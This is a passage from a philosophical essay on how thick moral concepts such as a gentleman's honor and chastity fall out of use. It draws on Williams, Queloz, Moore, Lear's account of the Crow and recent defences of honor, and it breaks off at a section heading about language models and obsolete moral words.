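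The choice would be less arbitrary if philosophers agreed on what makes a word refer to one thing and not another. According to one family of theories, a word refers to whatever fits most of what its users believe about it. But gentlemen believed that honor depended on their peers' opinion, and many believed that it also depended on conscience. Papineau (1996), in *Theory-Dependent Terms*, argues that nothing seems to decide which assumptions belong to the definition of a scientific term, but that this seldom makes the term's reference indeterminate. We can be less confident of this for "honor", because the things it might refer to are so similar.

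On causal theories of reference, a word refers to whatever its users were in contact with when they learned to apply it. This works for "water" because samples of water share a hidden nature that chemists could discover later. Honorable acts don't seem to share such a nature. If McDowell and Williams are right, a person has to understand the interest behind the concept to see what the acts have in common.

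Philosophers also disagree about whether a thick term's evaluation helps fix its reference. If it does, a critic who sees no merit in standing among one's peers would have to rule it out as what "honor" refers to. "He was bound in honor to fight" would then be false of the devout officer, even though all his friends would have called it true.

Papineau raised another difficulty about Field's own case. Field thought that many current scientific terms are indeterminate too. If "proper mass" is one of them, it is hard to see how any of Newton's statements could be simply true. "Integrity" has the same problem. It is also a thick term, and people disagree about whether integrity requires a man to keep a foolish promise. Someone who thinks it does not might deny that integrity required the officer to pay his gambling debts.

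Bishop and Stich (1998) criticize the common strategy of making issues in the philosophy of science depend on questions of reference. Their criticism has some force here, because much of what historians want to know about honor doesn't depend on what the word refers to. For example, Captain Robertson was bullied for not fighting, regardless of what "honor" referred to.

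## How reflection can end a concept without refuting it

The officers who bullied Captain Robertson thought they knew that he had disgraced himself. Few people would say so now, but it doesn't follow that the officers were mistaken. Williams thought that people who live by a thick concept can know things that their descendants cannot, because the descendants have reflected on the concept and can no longer use it as their own. His phrase for this, which many philosophers have found exasperating, was "in ethics, reflection can destroy knowledge". If he was right, a concept can end without anyone refuting it, even when much of what people said with it was true.

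### Williams's argument

The argument comes from chapter 8 of *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* and has seven steps.

1. Imagine a society in which everyone uses the same thick concepts and hardly anyone reflects on them. Williams calls it "hypertraditional" and admits that it is artificial.
2. A person knows something if she believes it, it is true, and her belief tracks the truth, meaning roughly that she would have believed something else if the facts had been different. Someone who sees that a die has come up six knows it, because if it had come up four she would have seen a four.
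3. Members of the hypertraditional society can track the truth with their thick concepts, because they withdraw a judgment when they learn that the facts were not as they supposed.
4. Whether their judgments are also true depends on what the judgments imply. On an objectivist model, the members are trying to find out the same truth about values that all other people are after, so their judgments imply answers to general questions, such as whether these are good ways to assess people. On a nonobjectivist model, their judgments are part of a way of life they have come to inhabit, and imply no answers to questions that nobody there has asked.
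5. On the objectivist model the members almost certainly lack ethical knowledge, because their judgments have implications that would not survive examination. On the nonobjectivist model they have a good deal of it.
6. People who start to reflect usually give up or replace some of their traditional concepts.
7. The general thoughts about what is right that take the place of these concepts do not amount to knowledge. So if the nonobjectivist model is correct, reflection can leave people with less ethical knowledge than they had.

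Georgian gentlemen were not hypertraditional, since they had all heard sermons against dueling, but they can illustrate how a thick judgment tracks the truth. A gentleman who believed that his friend was bound in honor to fight would have changed his mind on learning that the insult came from a shopkeeper, or that the offender had already apologized. If his belief was true, then he knew it. (He could not have known it of the devout officer if Field's rule applies to "honor", because an indeterminate sentence is not true.)

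Williams considered the objection that an observer who doesn't share a concept can't call sentences that use it true. "The boy is chaste" is true if and only if the boy is chaste, so it seems that anyone who calls the sentence true should be willing to say it himself, and the observer isn't. Williams answered with the example of a school whose pupils call one of the buildings "Weeds", a name only pupils may use. An outsider can't properly say that a boy is at Weeds, but he can report that a pupil said so and add that the pupil was right. Williams thought thick concepts were a deeper case of the same thing. The observer can't speak as the locals do because he doesn't belong to their culture, but that gives him no reason to think that what they say is false.

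The example is easier than the case of chastity, as Moore points out in *Williams on Ethics, Knowledge, and Reflection*, because the outsider can state the same fact using the building's ordinary name. Williams denied that any neutral word picks out what "chaste" does, so an observer of a society that values chastity cannot do the same.

A more serious dispute concerns the choice between the two models. Williams preferred the nonobjectivist one because of how people's agreement has to be explained, and a commentary by Moore, printed with a later edition of Williams's book, illustrates this with chastity. Chemists agree about oxygen partly because they have found out what oxygen is like. If Victorians agreed about which women were chaste, a full explanation also has to cover why they used the concept at all. That part will involve such things as inheritance, gossip and the church, as Hume's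 explanation did, and it need not suppose that the Victorians had discovered a merit in chastity. People have to live in some social world, but it doesn't have to contain this concept.

Hilary Putnam thought that all of Williams's arguments rest on his "absolute conception of the world", a description that any competent investigators could reach whatever their perspective, and he rejected that conception. If chemists' agreement depends on their perspective as much as the Victorians' did, Williams loses his main reason for preferring the nonobjectivist model. But he could claim less for science and still keep much of the contrast between the two kinds of agreement. A historian can explain why Victorians agreed about chastity without taking a view on whether it is a merit, but it is hard to see how anyone could explain why chemists agree about oxygen without taking a view on whether it exists.

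The claim that reflection supplies no ethical knowledge of its own is probably weaker. In *Unexceptional Moral Knowledge*, Williamson (2022) argues that if there are moral truths, people know some of them, and that the existence of groups with contrary moral beliefs doesn't refute a claim to moral knowledge. Scanlon recalls a narrower point from Samuel Scheffler's review of Williams's book. Ethical theorists use concepts such as consent, well-being and privacy, which have plenty of empirical content, as well as bare words like "right".

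Suppose that people in a village stop asking whether a girl is chaste and start asking whether she consented. They seem to have exchanged one kind of ethical knowledge for another, since "She didn't consent" can be true, and they will withdraw it if they learn that she did. This doesn't contradict Williams, who said only that abstract thoughts would "probably" replace the old concepts. But it suggests that people can lose the knowledge they had under one thick concept without having less ethical knowledge overall.

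### "If it was knowledge, we should still have it"

Truths about the past don't stop being true. If the Victorians knew that a certain woman was chaste, then she was chaste, and a biographer who has read all her letters should be able to know it too. If the biographer doesn't know it, perhaps the Victorians didn't know it either.

Williams thought that people in such cases lose the ability to form beliefs of a certain kind. He agreed that none of their true beliefs becomes false, and that they don't discover that they never knew what they thought they knew. In a 1995 remark that Queloz quotes, he explained that he meant people who "no longer have the concept" they once used to express certain beliefs, and so no longer sort the world in those terms. They see their earlier beliefs as an observer would, as knowledge they do not share.

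Nobody disputes that reflection can destroy knowledge in more ordinary ways. Moore mentions a juggler who thinks about what he is doing and can't go on, and a flustered examinee who starts to doubt an answer she knew a moment before. Both can recover what they knew while still thinking about it. Williams claims that people who lose ethical knowledge through reflection cannot recover it while they keep reflecting.

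Moore argued against this claim in 1991, assuming that anyone who explains how a judgment counts as knowledge must be prepared to make the judgment too. By 2003 he thought this assumption was too crude. He gave the example that in 1960 people knew that nobody had ever walked on the moon. We can see that they knew this, but we can't now share their knowledge by thinking that nobody has ever walked on the moon. We can think that nobody had done so before 1969, but people in 1960 were not thinking about 1969, and philosophers dispute whether any sentence available to us expresses exactly what they knew. In the ethical case, people have moved to a different ethical point of view rather than to a later date.

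The comparison isn't perfect, because we can still say, falsely, that nobody has ever walked on the moon, whereas people who have lost a thick concept can no longer sincerely make the old judgments.

Moore also finds an objection in Williams's own earlier book on Descartes, which held that knowledge is of a world that is there anyway. So if two people know things that nobody could combine into one outlook, there must be some account of how both views belong to a single world. Suppose a historian gives such an account of a duelist and a pacifist. She has to stand back from both men's judgments while keeping in view what each of them knows, which suggests that their knowledge can survive reflection. Moore replies that she has to see that each man has knowledge, but she need not share it. She can learn enough about an officers' mess in 1800 to understand why "He was bound in honor to fight"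 was true there, without using "honor" in that way herself.

Moore (2024), in *More on Williams on Ethical Knowledge and Reflection*, again defends Williams against the charge of incoherence. Queloz counts Crispin Wright, J. E. J. Altham and Simon Blackburn among Williams's critics, and describes Rosen's 2022 re-examination as ultimately critical too.

Queloz thinks Williams's claim is defensible if we take it to be about confidence. Reflection weakens people's confidence in a concept until they can no longer use it in the engaged way. They can still use it in the disengaged way, and so can see that other people have knowledge under it, but they hold that knowledge "at arm's length". His example is the ancient Greek concept of *thumos*, something in a person that he feels and thinks with and can even address. A modern scholar can learn to tell true remarks about *thumos* from false ones,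 but he won't add "I can address my *thumos*" to the things he knows about himself.

This probably doesn't fully answer the original complaint. Ruth, who sees no merit in chastity, accepts that Clara is chaste in the sense that Clara's grandfather intends. She is right about this, and would change her mind if she learned that Clara had a secret lover. By Williams's own account of knowledge, then, Ruth seems to know that Clara is chaste. She has no inclination to admire Clara for it, but it is odd to call that a gap in her knowledge. Queloz would say that the knowledge isn't hers because she doesn't respond to the reasons that go with it. Moore admits in his discussion of the moon that how we count the things people know is partly a matter of terminology, and that seems true here too.

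The loss is easier to see in doubtful cases, such as the woman on a bicycle. Ruth has to guess what people who valued chastity would have said about the woman, and Ruth's grandchildren may have no idea. Once nobody can settle new cases, people have lost a kind of knowledge in an ordinary sense, even if the old judgments are still recorded.

People who have abandoned a thick concept may not be able to simply take it up again. Moore compares the concepts of Euclid's geometry, which people could conceivably abandon altogether now that physicists have found that physical space is not Euclidean. A mathematician could always revive those concepts for purely theoretical purposes, but nobody can use a thick concept in earnest without some commitment to acting on it. Moore imagines people who use a thick concept because they think it marks a genetic difference. Once they learn that no such difference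 exists, the line they used to draw will look arbitrary to them, and it is hard to see how they could trust the concept again.

Williams thought that people could become less reflective but couldn't knowingly make themselves so. He quoted Thomas Paine's remark that "though man may be kept ignorant, he cannot be made ignorant". Moore is more skeptical about this part of the doctrine, which may mean only that recovering the concept would be very hard, for psychological or social reasons. If so, the examinee's case and the ethical one differ only in degree.

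### How alternatives weaken confidence

Williams settled on "confidence" as his account of ethical conviction after rejecting the views that it must be a kind of certainty or that it comes from a decision. Faith in certainty is no help to people who can't agree on what to be certain about. Williams also thought a conviction must in some sense come to a person, so someone who was aware of having merely decided to be convinced would not be. And people who are uncertain in ethics are uncertain what to decide. Confidence depends largely on upbringing, institutions and public discussion. Arguments can strengthen or weaken it, but philosophers can't tell people how to produce it.

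Queloz describes more exactly how people lose it. According to him, three conditions are together enough to drain someone's confidence in a concept:

- there are alternatives to the concept, real or imagined;
- the person who is reflecting on it is aware of them;
- she sees no independent reason to prefer her own concept.

He takes an early example of such awareness from Herodotus. The Persian king Darius asked some Greeks, who burned their dead fathers, how much he would have to pay them to eat the bodies instead. They said no sum would be enough. He then asked the Callatiae, who ate their dead fathers, what payment they would accept to burn them, and they begged him not to speak of such horrors. Neither group seems to have lost any confidence in its own custom, so learning that other people think differently is not enough to cause that loss.

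Whether a concept survives reflection therefore depends largely on whether people can find independent reasons for using it, meaning reasons they can state without relying on the concept itself or on others that grew up with it. Nobody at Charlemagne's court had the concept of online privacy, but this doesn't trouble anyone who uses it now, because the arrival of computers explains both why they lacked it and why we need it. The concept of a human right is harder to defend in this way. People have widely used it in something like its present form only since the 1970s, and it isn't obvious why earlier societies did without it.

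John Stuart Mill observed that the same causes that made a man a Churchman in London would have made him a Confucian in Beijing. This might unsettle a Churchman, but if he then found good reasons for his faith, he could count himself lucky to have been born in London. Queloz thinks it is worse if he finds none. Learning that he had been bound to become a Churchman wouldn't help, since that would give him no reason to remain one.

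English gentlemen knew about alternatives to their code long before they stopped dueling, since any clergyman could have told them to forgive insults. If Appiah is right, they lost a reason for preferring the code when merchants took up dueling and it no longer set gentlemen apart. But the wish to stand above merchants belongs to the same outlook as the code, and Queloz's standard requires a reason independent of that outlook. The wish could not have vindicated their confidence even in 1750. Queloz's account still fits, because he says that confidence suffers when people *see* no independent reason, and a gentleman who thought he had one would have gone on trusting the code. Historians who apply the account therefore have to ask which reasons satisfied people at the time, even if those reasons now look poor.

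Chastity fits more easily. The mother of 1975 who can't think of her unmarried daughter as ruined has met the alternative to chastity in her own family, and can hardly avoid asking herself what is wrong with it. If her best reason against it was the risk of a fatherless child, contraception has greatly weakened that reason. A devout Catholic mother who knows the same things about the alternative may keep her confidence in chastity, because she believes that sex has a purpose her daughter is ignoring.

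### Knowing that a concept is right for us

Williams thought the most we can hope for is that a thick concept survives reflection. We could then have knowledge *under* the concept, but could not know that it belongs to the best set of concepts. He allowed that an inquiry into human nature might in principle show one kind of life to be the best for human beings, which would give people good reason to use the thick concepts that belong to it. But he doubted that this would succeed, because there are many forms of human excellence and they don't all fit together.

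Queloz thinks this sets the standard too high. To support our confidence in a concept, we need to know only that it is the best one for us in our circumstances, not that it is the best one absolutely. He thinks we can sometimes know this. We may lose this knowledge when our circumstances change.

Hume's account of chastity shows how people might know that the reason for a moral concept no longer holds. Suppose he was right that fathers in 1740 would not support their children unless they were confident of being the father, and that only women's fear of disgrace could give them that confidence. A villager who understood this could have told a traveler who described a country where nobody cared about chastity why her own village needed it. Her descendants, with their own wages and paternity tests, could know that this reason no longer applies.

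Even in 1740, though, the villager would have known only that the concept met a need. To know that it was the best one available, she would have had to compare it with others, such as a concept of marital fidelity that bound husbands as strictly as wives and left elderly widows alone. She would also have had to decide whom it should be best for, since husbands had the assurance while an unmarried girl who took a lover bore nearly all the burden. Williams might say that the facts do not guide how we apply general words like "best". Queloz can reply that he ties the word to people's needs, which anyone can investigate. This is a good reply where everyone needs much the same thing, as with online privacy, but it is less helpful with chastity, because the needs of fathers and daughters conflicted.

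### When judging a dead way of life has a point

Williams thought that even if people can't show that their ethical outlook is the correct one, it is confused to conclude that every society is right by its own standards and should leave the others alone, because the demand for universal tolerance is itself a moral demand on everyone. He also rejected the idea that "wrong" really means "wrong for us". A society that has never met another way of life has no reason to limit its judgments to itself, and once it meets one, it already has to decide how to respond.

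Bernard Williams accepted what he called the relativism of distance, the view that words like "right" and "wrong" are out of place in judging an outlook that confronts us only notionally. A confrontation between two outlooks is real if both are real options for the same group of people, and notional otherwise. An outlook is a real option for a group if they already live by it or could do so in their actual circumstances without deceiving themselves.

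Williams applied this relativism to whole outlooks more than to single acts. One can still call a dead man brave or vain, but Williams thought this often means taking the man out of the practices in which he lived. *A Humanistic Discipline* (2020), a lecture on Williams, stresses that the relativism also applies only across time, never between cultures that exist at the same time. So it does not exempt the men who arranged Banaz Mahmod's murder from moral judgment, since they lived in the same city as the people who judged them.

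Social justice is the one exception Williams was prepared to make for the past, according to *Bernard Williams on the History of Ethical Views and Practices*. Past societies had ideas of justice from which modern ones descend, and we can ask whether people accepted a hierarchy only because of the power it was supposed to justify. On these grounds we can surely still call it unjust that an eighteenth-century girl lost her place in society over an affair for which her lover suffered nothing. Wollstonecraft said much the same at the time, so we would not be bringing in a standard foreign to the period.

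Queloz thinks that how far we need to judge a past way of life depends on whether we are under pressure to settle a practical question, and that distance in time is only a rough guide to this. Suppose the army has to decide whether to name a barracks after an officer who killed a man in a duel. Nobody shares the officer's way of life any more, but somebody has to judge it, because people will read the name as praise. When no practical decision depends on the answer, there is little point in saying that the Duke of Wellington should have sued Winchilsea instead of fighting him. Williams mocked the idea of imagining oneself as "Kant at the court of King Arthur". It is more useful to ask why Wellington thought he had to fight, and what in our own situation makes that necessity so hard for us to feel.

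A way of life can also stop being a real option while people who lived it are still alive. Bossen and Gates interviewed elderly women whose mothers had bound their feet. No Chinese family is now considering footbinding, so the confrontation is notional by Williams's definition. Yet an interviewer still has to decide how to speak about what these women's mothers did. Queloz's version explains better than Williams's why this judgment matters.

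### Telling lost confidence from refutation

The line between refuting a concept and losing confidence in it is less sharp than Williams's claim suggests, because people often lose confidence in a concept when they find that a belief connected with it is false. On Moore's account of reflection, such a discovery shows that the concept does not play the role people thought it did, which is different from showing that their judgments were mistaken. The test is again whether people could have dropped the false belief and kept using the concept. Someone who stops believing in God's command can still use the concept of chastity, so if she gives it up, she has lost confidence in it. But if people in Moore's other example took "carries a certain gene" to be part of what their word meant, the geneticists refuted their concept.

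What people say about their past judgments is better evidence of how a concept ended than the fact that they stopped making those judgments. An old officer in the 1860s who said "We had to fight in those days" was still treating the obligation to duel as real, though no longer binding. If he said "We thought we had to fight, but we never did", he was denying that the obligation had ever existed. *Middlemarch* is closer to the first remark. The narrator doesn't deny that Casaubon is a man of honor according to the code, but thinks no better of him for it. One novel is slight evidence, though, and George Eliot never had to respond to a challenge to a duel herself.

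The way the loss of a concept spread can also help show why people gave it up. If a discovery was the reason, people should have given up the concept after they heard of the discovery, and even those who gained from the concept should have been persuaded. If they lost confidence in the concept instead, we would expect the change to follow contact with other ways of living, and to go further among people with less reason to prefer their own.

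It is unclear whether honor was refuted in the 1840s or whether gentlemen lost confidence in it. They learned nothing new about dueling then, which counts against refutation. But many officers may have stopped dueling only to keep their commissions, and the quarrels of 1862 suggest that many gentlemen still trusted the code. Their confidence seems to have faded later and more slowly than dueling did.

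Polls on premarital sex cannot show whether chastity was refuted or people lost confidence in it, but an interviewer could have found out by asking about a particular person. Suppose a woman had once called a cousin unchaste. If she now said that this was true but no reason to think badly of her cousin, that would show lost confidence. If she said it was false, that would point toward refutation, though not conclusively, since she might only have learned that the gossip about her cousin was untrue.

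Letters and diaries from the time would be better still, because people tend to misremember their past opinions as matching their present ones. Even "I was wrong about her" is ambiguous. The writer may be admitting to a factual mistake, to unkindness, or to judging her in a way that no woman ever deserved. Only the last is a judgment about the concept.

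## How to judge whether a loss was a gain, and whether to revive the concept

A woman who decided that nobody had ever deserved to be called unchaste would be glad that people had stopped using the concept. Several twentieth-century philosophers, however, thought that the disappearance of moral concepts had damaged people in ways they might not notice.

### Losing concepts as damage

In *Against Dryness* (1961), quoted in The Marginalian (2019), Iris Murdoch wrote that modern people had suffered "a general loss of concepts". She blamed a mistaken picture of the person as "a brave naked will surrounded by an easily comprehended empirical world" (quoted in *Elegy for Iris*, an editorial in the journal *Philosophy*). Someone who accepts this picture has little use for thick concepts, because if the facts are plain and the will just chooses among them, *good* and *right* are enough to record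 its choices. Murdoch thought moral life was harder than this and other people were more difficult to understand, so people needed more concepts for describing one another.

Alasdair MacIntyre's *After Virtue* (1981) begins with an imaginary disaster in which mobs destroy science and later generations piece together what they can from the remains. They talk about neutrinos and specific gravity but lack the theories that gave these words their meaning. MacIntyre suggested that something similar had really happened to morality. According to *A Book in Progress Part 18* (Malik 2012), he thought the disorder kept people from noticing it, because everyone still says "ought" and "should".

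MacIntyre's historical example comes from Polynesia, where Captain Cook's sailors in the 1770s thought the islanders' sexual habits lax and were surprised that the islanders strictly forbade men and women to eat together. The islanders said this was taboo but could tell the sailors little about what the word meant. MacIntyre inferred that the rules had outlived the beliefs that once explained them, which would account for how easily King Kamehameha II abolished the taboos in Hawaii in 1819. MacIntyre thought modern talk of moral obligation had outlived the beliefs that once explained it in much the same way.

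Hawaiian women could not eat pork, coconuts or most kinds of banana, so Kaʻahumanu had good reason to want the taboos gone whether or not anybody remembered what they were for. She was a widow of the previous king, and according to The Objective Standard's *The Need for Philosophy in the Islands of the Blessed*, her father had given her to him to raise when she was ten. She pressed his son, the new king, to end the taboos. Other Hawaiians still took them seriously, and the new king's cousin died in battle defending them. Their loss was probably a gain for women, even if MacIntyre was right that it left Hawaiians with fewer moral ideas to set against those of the missionaries who arrived in 1820.

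In her 1988 article "Losing Your Concepts", the philosopher Cora Diamond asked what people lose when they lose a concept. She thought that having a concept involves more than sorting things correctly and approving or disapproving of them. "Human being" and "Homo sapiens" apply to the same creatures, and the difference between them isn't one of approval. Someone who could identify every member of the species, but saw a funeral only as a way of disposing of a body, would lack most of the concept of a human being. If this is right, people could keep using a moral word fluently after losing much of what it once helped them understand about their own lives. They might not complain, because they could no longer say what was missing.

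That makes the claim of damage hard to check. People may feel that nothing is wrong whether they have outgrown a bad concept or forgotten a good one. Murdoch and MacIntyre were also writing about moral vocabulary as a whole, and a reader can agree with them about that and still be glad that particular concepts, such as a gentleman's honor, are gone.

### The Crow and the end of counting coups

The Crow people of the western United States lost important concepts without anybody refuting them or reflecting on them. Jonathan Lear, a philosopher and psychoanalyst, examined their case in *Radical Hope* (2006). The Crow lived by hunting buffalo and fought neighboring tribes to keep enough land for it. A warrior could plant a special stick in the ground in front of the enemy, and then had to hold that line or die. Such feats were called coups, and men who had many of them received the highest honor.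 Lear thinks the practice suited nomads because their territory moved with them, and they needed enemies to recognize its current boundary.

Near the end of the nineteenth century the buffalo disappeared, and the Crow moved to a reservation under pressure from the United States government. Decades later their chief, Plenty Coups, told his life story to a white writer and ended it there. "After this nothing happened", he said. Lear thinks Plenty Coups meant that nothing anyone did could still count as the kind of event that had made up a Crow life. He doesn't read it as a remark about depression.

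Lear explains the idea with a restaurant. If the last buffalo has died, a customer can still order a buffalo hamburger, but he can't get one. If there are no restaurants any more, he can't even order. A Crow man on the reservation could push a stick into the ground, but with no tribal wars he could not count a coup or fail to count one. Similarly, if an Englishman sent a challenge today, the man who received it might laugh or call the police, but he would not be declining a duel in the sense that mattered in 1800.

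These losses differ in how much else remains. Taylor points out that if classical music concerts ended tomorrow, a violinist would suffer badly but could still be a parent, a churchgoer or a success in business. Among the Crow, girls as well as boys took their names from a famous man's exploits, and prayers were largely about war. After that way of life ended, one woman said, "I am trying to live a life I do not understand."

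The Crow gave up the concept of a coup because there was no longer anything it applied to, not because they had found a mistake in it or lost confidence in it. Courage was harder to give up because they still needed it, but they no longer knew what a courageous act would look like. Plenty Coups found an answer in a dream he had reported when he was young. It foretold the end of the buffalo and advised the Crow to be like the chickadee, a bird that learns by listening to others. He led them into farming, urged young people to go to university, and took delegations to Washington that kept large areas of land in Crow hands.

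Taylor calls this a "thinner" concept of courage. Courage now means facing a dangerous and unclear situation without illusions, and it no longer has to involve battle. Lear thinks Plenty Coups also showed "radical hope," or hope for something good that one doesn't yet have the concepts to understand. The Sioux chief Sitting Bull thought it dishonorable to cooperate with the government at all. Chokr, in a review titled *Radical Hope*, asks on Sitting Bull's behalf whether the Crow survived only by ceasing to be Crow.

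Plenty Coups's success makes the loss less complete but doesn't make it a gain. The Crow did not choose the loss, and the new concept of courage was a way of coping with what other people had done to them.

### When losing a way of knowing is a gain

Queloz agrees that people can lose knowledge when they lose a concept, but denies that this always makes them worse off. He imagines a young man who carelessly uses a slang term that expresses a derogatory thick concept. The term tracks features that anyone can observe, so the young man's judgments can be true, and he can know that they are. As he grows up, he comes to find this way of connecting those features with contempt ethically or politically objectionable. He can still tell whom his old friends would apply the term to, but he no longer counts judgments made with it among the things he knows. He thinks he is better for having fewer ways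 of sorting people.

An example from Williams makes the claim more plausible. A businessman discussing his competitors says that of course he and his colleagues could have them killed, but that they should rule this out from the start. His conclusion is right, but something has gone wrong with him, because the thought should never have occurred to him. Queloz infers that moral education has to teach people to think in some terms and not in others. He accepts Murdoch's point that people can make moral progress by gaining concepts, but objects to treating this as the only way.

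If the slang term rests on a false presupposition, as Eklund thinks "slutty" does, the young man may never have had any knowledge to lose, and the change is even easier to count as a gain. But the main difficulty is telling whether the reasons for giving up a concept are good, and in this example they are good by stipulation. A young man who dropped the concept of cruelty under the influence of brutal friends might also think he had matured.

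Philosophers who study new concepts face the same problem. In the Syndicate symposium on Congdon's book, Kristina Gehrman discusses critics who oppose same-sex marriage because they think marriage itself is an unequal institution that people should abandon. She observes that nobody could learn whether these critics were right until many couples had married, when it would be too late to undo the change. Giving up a concept is similar, since people who want it back may find they can no longer use it in earnest.

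### Asking who would need the concept

Queloz proposes judging a concept by whether the people using it need it. On his account, that need arises from the combination of their concerns, what they can and cannot do, and their circumstances. He calls a simplified description of all three a need matrix.

His example is *poisonous*. People want to avoid substances that harm their bodies. They can't tolerate many such substances, they live where these substances occur, and they can warn one another. They therefore need a concept that marks these substances as harmful and to be avoided. If any of the three conditions were missing, they would not need the concept. For example, animals that no substance could harm would have no use for it, even if toadstools grew around them.

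A concept usually doesn't show the need behind it, so one has to work backwards by asking who would need a concept like it. Queloz compares this to digging up a can opener in a future where everyone lives on vitamin pills. The people who find it could work out that its makers kept food in cans. They could also reject the guess that it was a musical instrument, because that would not fit its shape or the noises it makes.

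The next step is to check whether the conditions in the matrix hold for the people in question, whether the concept would serve the concern under those conditions, and whether people who think about the concern still want it satisfied. It also helps to vary the conditions one at a time to see how easily the need could disappear or come back.

Honor and chastity each need more than one matrix, because people used them for several purposes at once. The table gives two for each.

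| | Honor as a guarantee of a man's word | Honor as a mark of rank | Chastity on Hume's account | Chastity on Aquinas's account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concern | Knowing whom to trust | Staying above merchants and servants | Getting fathers to support their children | Letting reason govern sexual desire, in keeping with the purpose of sex |
| Limits on what people could do | They could seldom check one another's claims | Money alone no longer set them apart | They could not reliably prevent pregnancy or prove paternity | Desire easily overpowers reason |
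| Circumstances | Loans and appointments depended on personal reputation | Rank brought power and office | Children depended on a father's earnings | Much the same in every age |
| Do the conditions still hold? | Partly | Much less | Much less | Yes |
| Do people still want the concern satisfied? | Yes | Few admit to it | Yes | The part about reason, widely; the part about purpose, mainly religious people |

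A gentleman's honor does badly in the first column even for 1800. People needed a concept that identified men whose word could be trusted, but a liar who was willing to fight a duel kept his honor, and the code made it dangerous to call him a liar. That danger may have made everyone more careful about what they said, which is roughly Mandeville's reason for calling honor a necessary evil, but being careful not to give offense is not the same as being honest. Contracts, references and credit records now provide much of the assurance people wanted from a gentleman's word.

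Honor did serve as a mark of rank, at least until merchants took up dueling. Queloz draws a comparison with politics. A party that redraws electoral boundaries in its own favor serves its wish to win, but citizens who want fair elections have good reason to reject its map. Likewise, the rank that honor protected suited gentlemen but not the people they looked down on. People who think a servant's dignity equals a colonel's should regard the loss of honor's link to rank as a gain.

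Part of the need for honor returns in some circumstances. A teenager in a neighborhood where the police seldom come when called may have a use for a reputation for fighting, as the herders who had no police did. Telling him that honor is obsolete would be poor advice if he suffers for every insult he lets pass. It would make more sense to change his circumstances so that he has less use for the concept.

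On Hume's account, the need for chastity has shrunk a great deal. It would grow again in a country that restricted contraception and stopped supporting poor mothers. Even then, the need would be smaller than Hume described, since a paternity test can reassure a husband or be used to make a lover pay. Queloz distinguishes between a need that arises from one concern and the need that remains after people have balanced all their concerns. But the matrix doesn't specify how much an unmarried girl's interests should weigh against a husband's.

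Two people could agree about all the facts and still disagree about whether the decline of Aquinas's concept of chastity is a loss. It is a loss for a Catholic who believes that God fixed the purpose of sex, because nothing about modern life has removed the concern that the concept served. Somebody who accepts only that reason should restrain desire can make do with *self-control*, *fidelity* and *consent*, none of which requires unmarried couples to abstain.

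Anscombe might have objected to the whole procedure, since she denied that the value of chastity comes from its usefulness. Queloz can reply that a person may need a concept without thinking about the need when using it, so someone who values chastity for its own sake isn't mistaken about her motives. But this reply won't satisfy people who think chastity is a virtue whether or not anyone needs it, because for them the test measures the wrong thing.

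The case of the Crow shows a different limit of this test. On the reservation they had no boundaries to defend against rival tribes, so by this test nobody needed the concept of a coup any longer. That seems true, but it doesn't show whether the Crow were harmed, because the harm lay in the change in their circumstances. Before calling the loss of a concept a gain, one has to ask whether the change that made it useless was good. Reliable contraception and factory yarn are easy to defend as good changes, but the destruction of the buffalo is not.

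### Proposals to bring honor back

A concept that fails in its old form may pass in a revised one, which is roughly what defenders of honor hope. Sharon Krause, a political theorist, argues in *Liberalism with Honor* (2002) that free societies need people who will take risks to resist the abuse of power, and that honor can make them do it. According to the Hoover Institution review of her book, she takes the idea partly from Montesquieu, who thought that French nobles checked their king because they cared about their own distinction and code. She defines honor as including a code of principles, an ambition to live up to it, and recognition from other people.

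One of Krause's examples is Rosa Parks, who refused to give up her bus seat to a white man in 1955. According to the Claremont Review of Books, Krause thinks Parks acted on a belief about what she owed herself and what others owed her, and that neither self-interest nor compassion explains her refusal. Krause makes similar claims about Frederick Douglass, who escaped from slavery and campaigned against it, and about the campaigners for women's votes.

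Governments and majorities still abuse their power, so people still need to resist them, but it is less clear that they need honor to do so. Krause admits that Douglass, when he fought a man who was trying to break him, could not have been looking for fame. Many of the women reformers received abuse instead of recognition. If they acted on principle and self-respect alone, *integrity* seems to describe them well enough, without the part of honor that depends on other people's opinion. Krause calls Douglass's case a partial embodiment of honor, which preserves the definition but makes him a weaker example of it.

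In her review of Kwame Anthony Appiah's *The Honor Code* (2010), Krause (2011) objects that his cases often show only a concern for reputation. Kang Youwei, for example, complained that footbinding made China ridiculous, but hardly mentioned a code or the self-respect that comes from keeping it. Krause agrees with Appiah that mixed motives are useful, because a wish for respect moves people more reliably than altruism does. Both admire Ian Fishback, an American officer who reported the abuse of prisoners in Iraq at some risk to his career.

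In *Why Honor Matters* (2018), Tamler Sommers argues that societies that rely on dignity alone have lost some of their courage, solidarity and sense of personal responsibility. He admits that honor can lead to violence and wants institutions to contain it. For example, he favors restorative justice, in which an offender has to face the person he harmed, because victims often want an answer from the offender that a prison sentence doesn't provide.

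Violence is the most obvious objection to reviving honor. The British army's declaration of 1844 suggests that an honor code can stop requiring people to fight, but some of honor's old uses, such as deterring sheep thieves, depended on violence. Krause's use of honor to encourage protest doesn't, so the objection is weaker against reviving honor for that purpose than for deterring insults.

The objection about rank is more serious. Appiah thinks that honor is compatible with equality, and Krause wants it to serve equal rights. A bus passenger can earn it as well as a duke. But the slaveholders of the American South had a strong sense of honor and used it to defend slavery. Krause treats them as a warning about what happens when nobody checks a community's power or the code it lives by. This suggests that the code determines whether people act well, and honor only makes them more determined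 to follow it. Reviving honor would then strengthen bad codes along with good ones. Its defenders can reply that the same is true of courage and loyalty, which nobody proposes to abolish, but those concepts don't need to be revived.

Under many codes a family's honor has depended on controlling what its women do. Krause's definition doesn't exclude this. The men who murdered Banaz Mahmod had a code, wanted to live up to it, and cared about their relatives' opinion. A defender of honor has to say that their code was wrong, which requires moral principles from outside honor. Appiah proposes changing the code from within, by making such killings shameful to the people who now excuse them, as footbinding became shameful to Chinese officials. He and Krause both praise Mukhtaran Bibi, a Pakistani woman who publicly resisted abuse of this kind. Her example shows that a woman can claim honor for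 herself instead of being responsible for her family's.

A revival also needs people whose opinion matters enough to keep someone to a code. Krause follows the political theorist Michael Walzer, who suggests that clubs, professions and other voluntary groups could supply honor on a small scale. The Hoover Institution reviewer doubts that people will take any one code seriously if they can choose among many, and this seems right, because a member whom one group despises can usually join another. Banaz Mahmod left her husband but could not escape her family's code. Honor had the most power over what people did in groups like hers, which members could hardly leave.

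## What a language model trained on old texts should do with obsolete moral words

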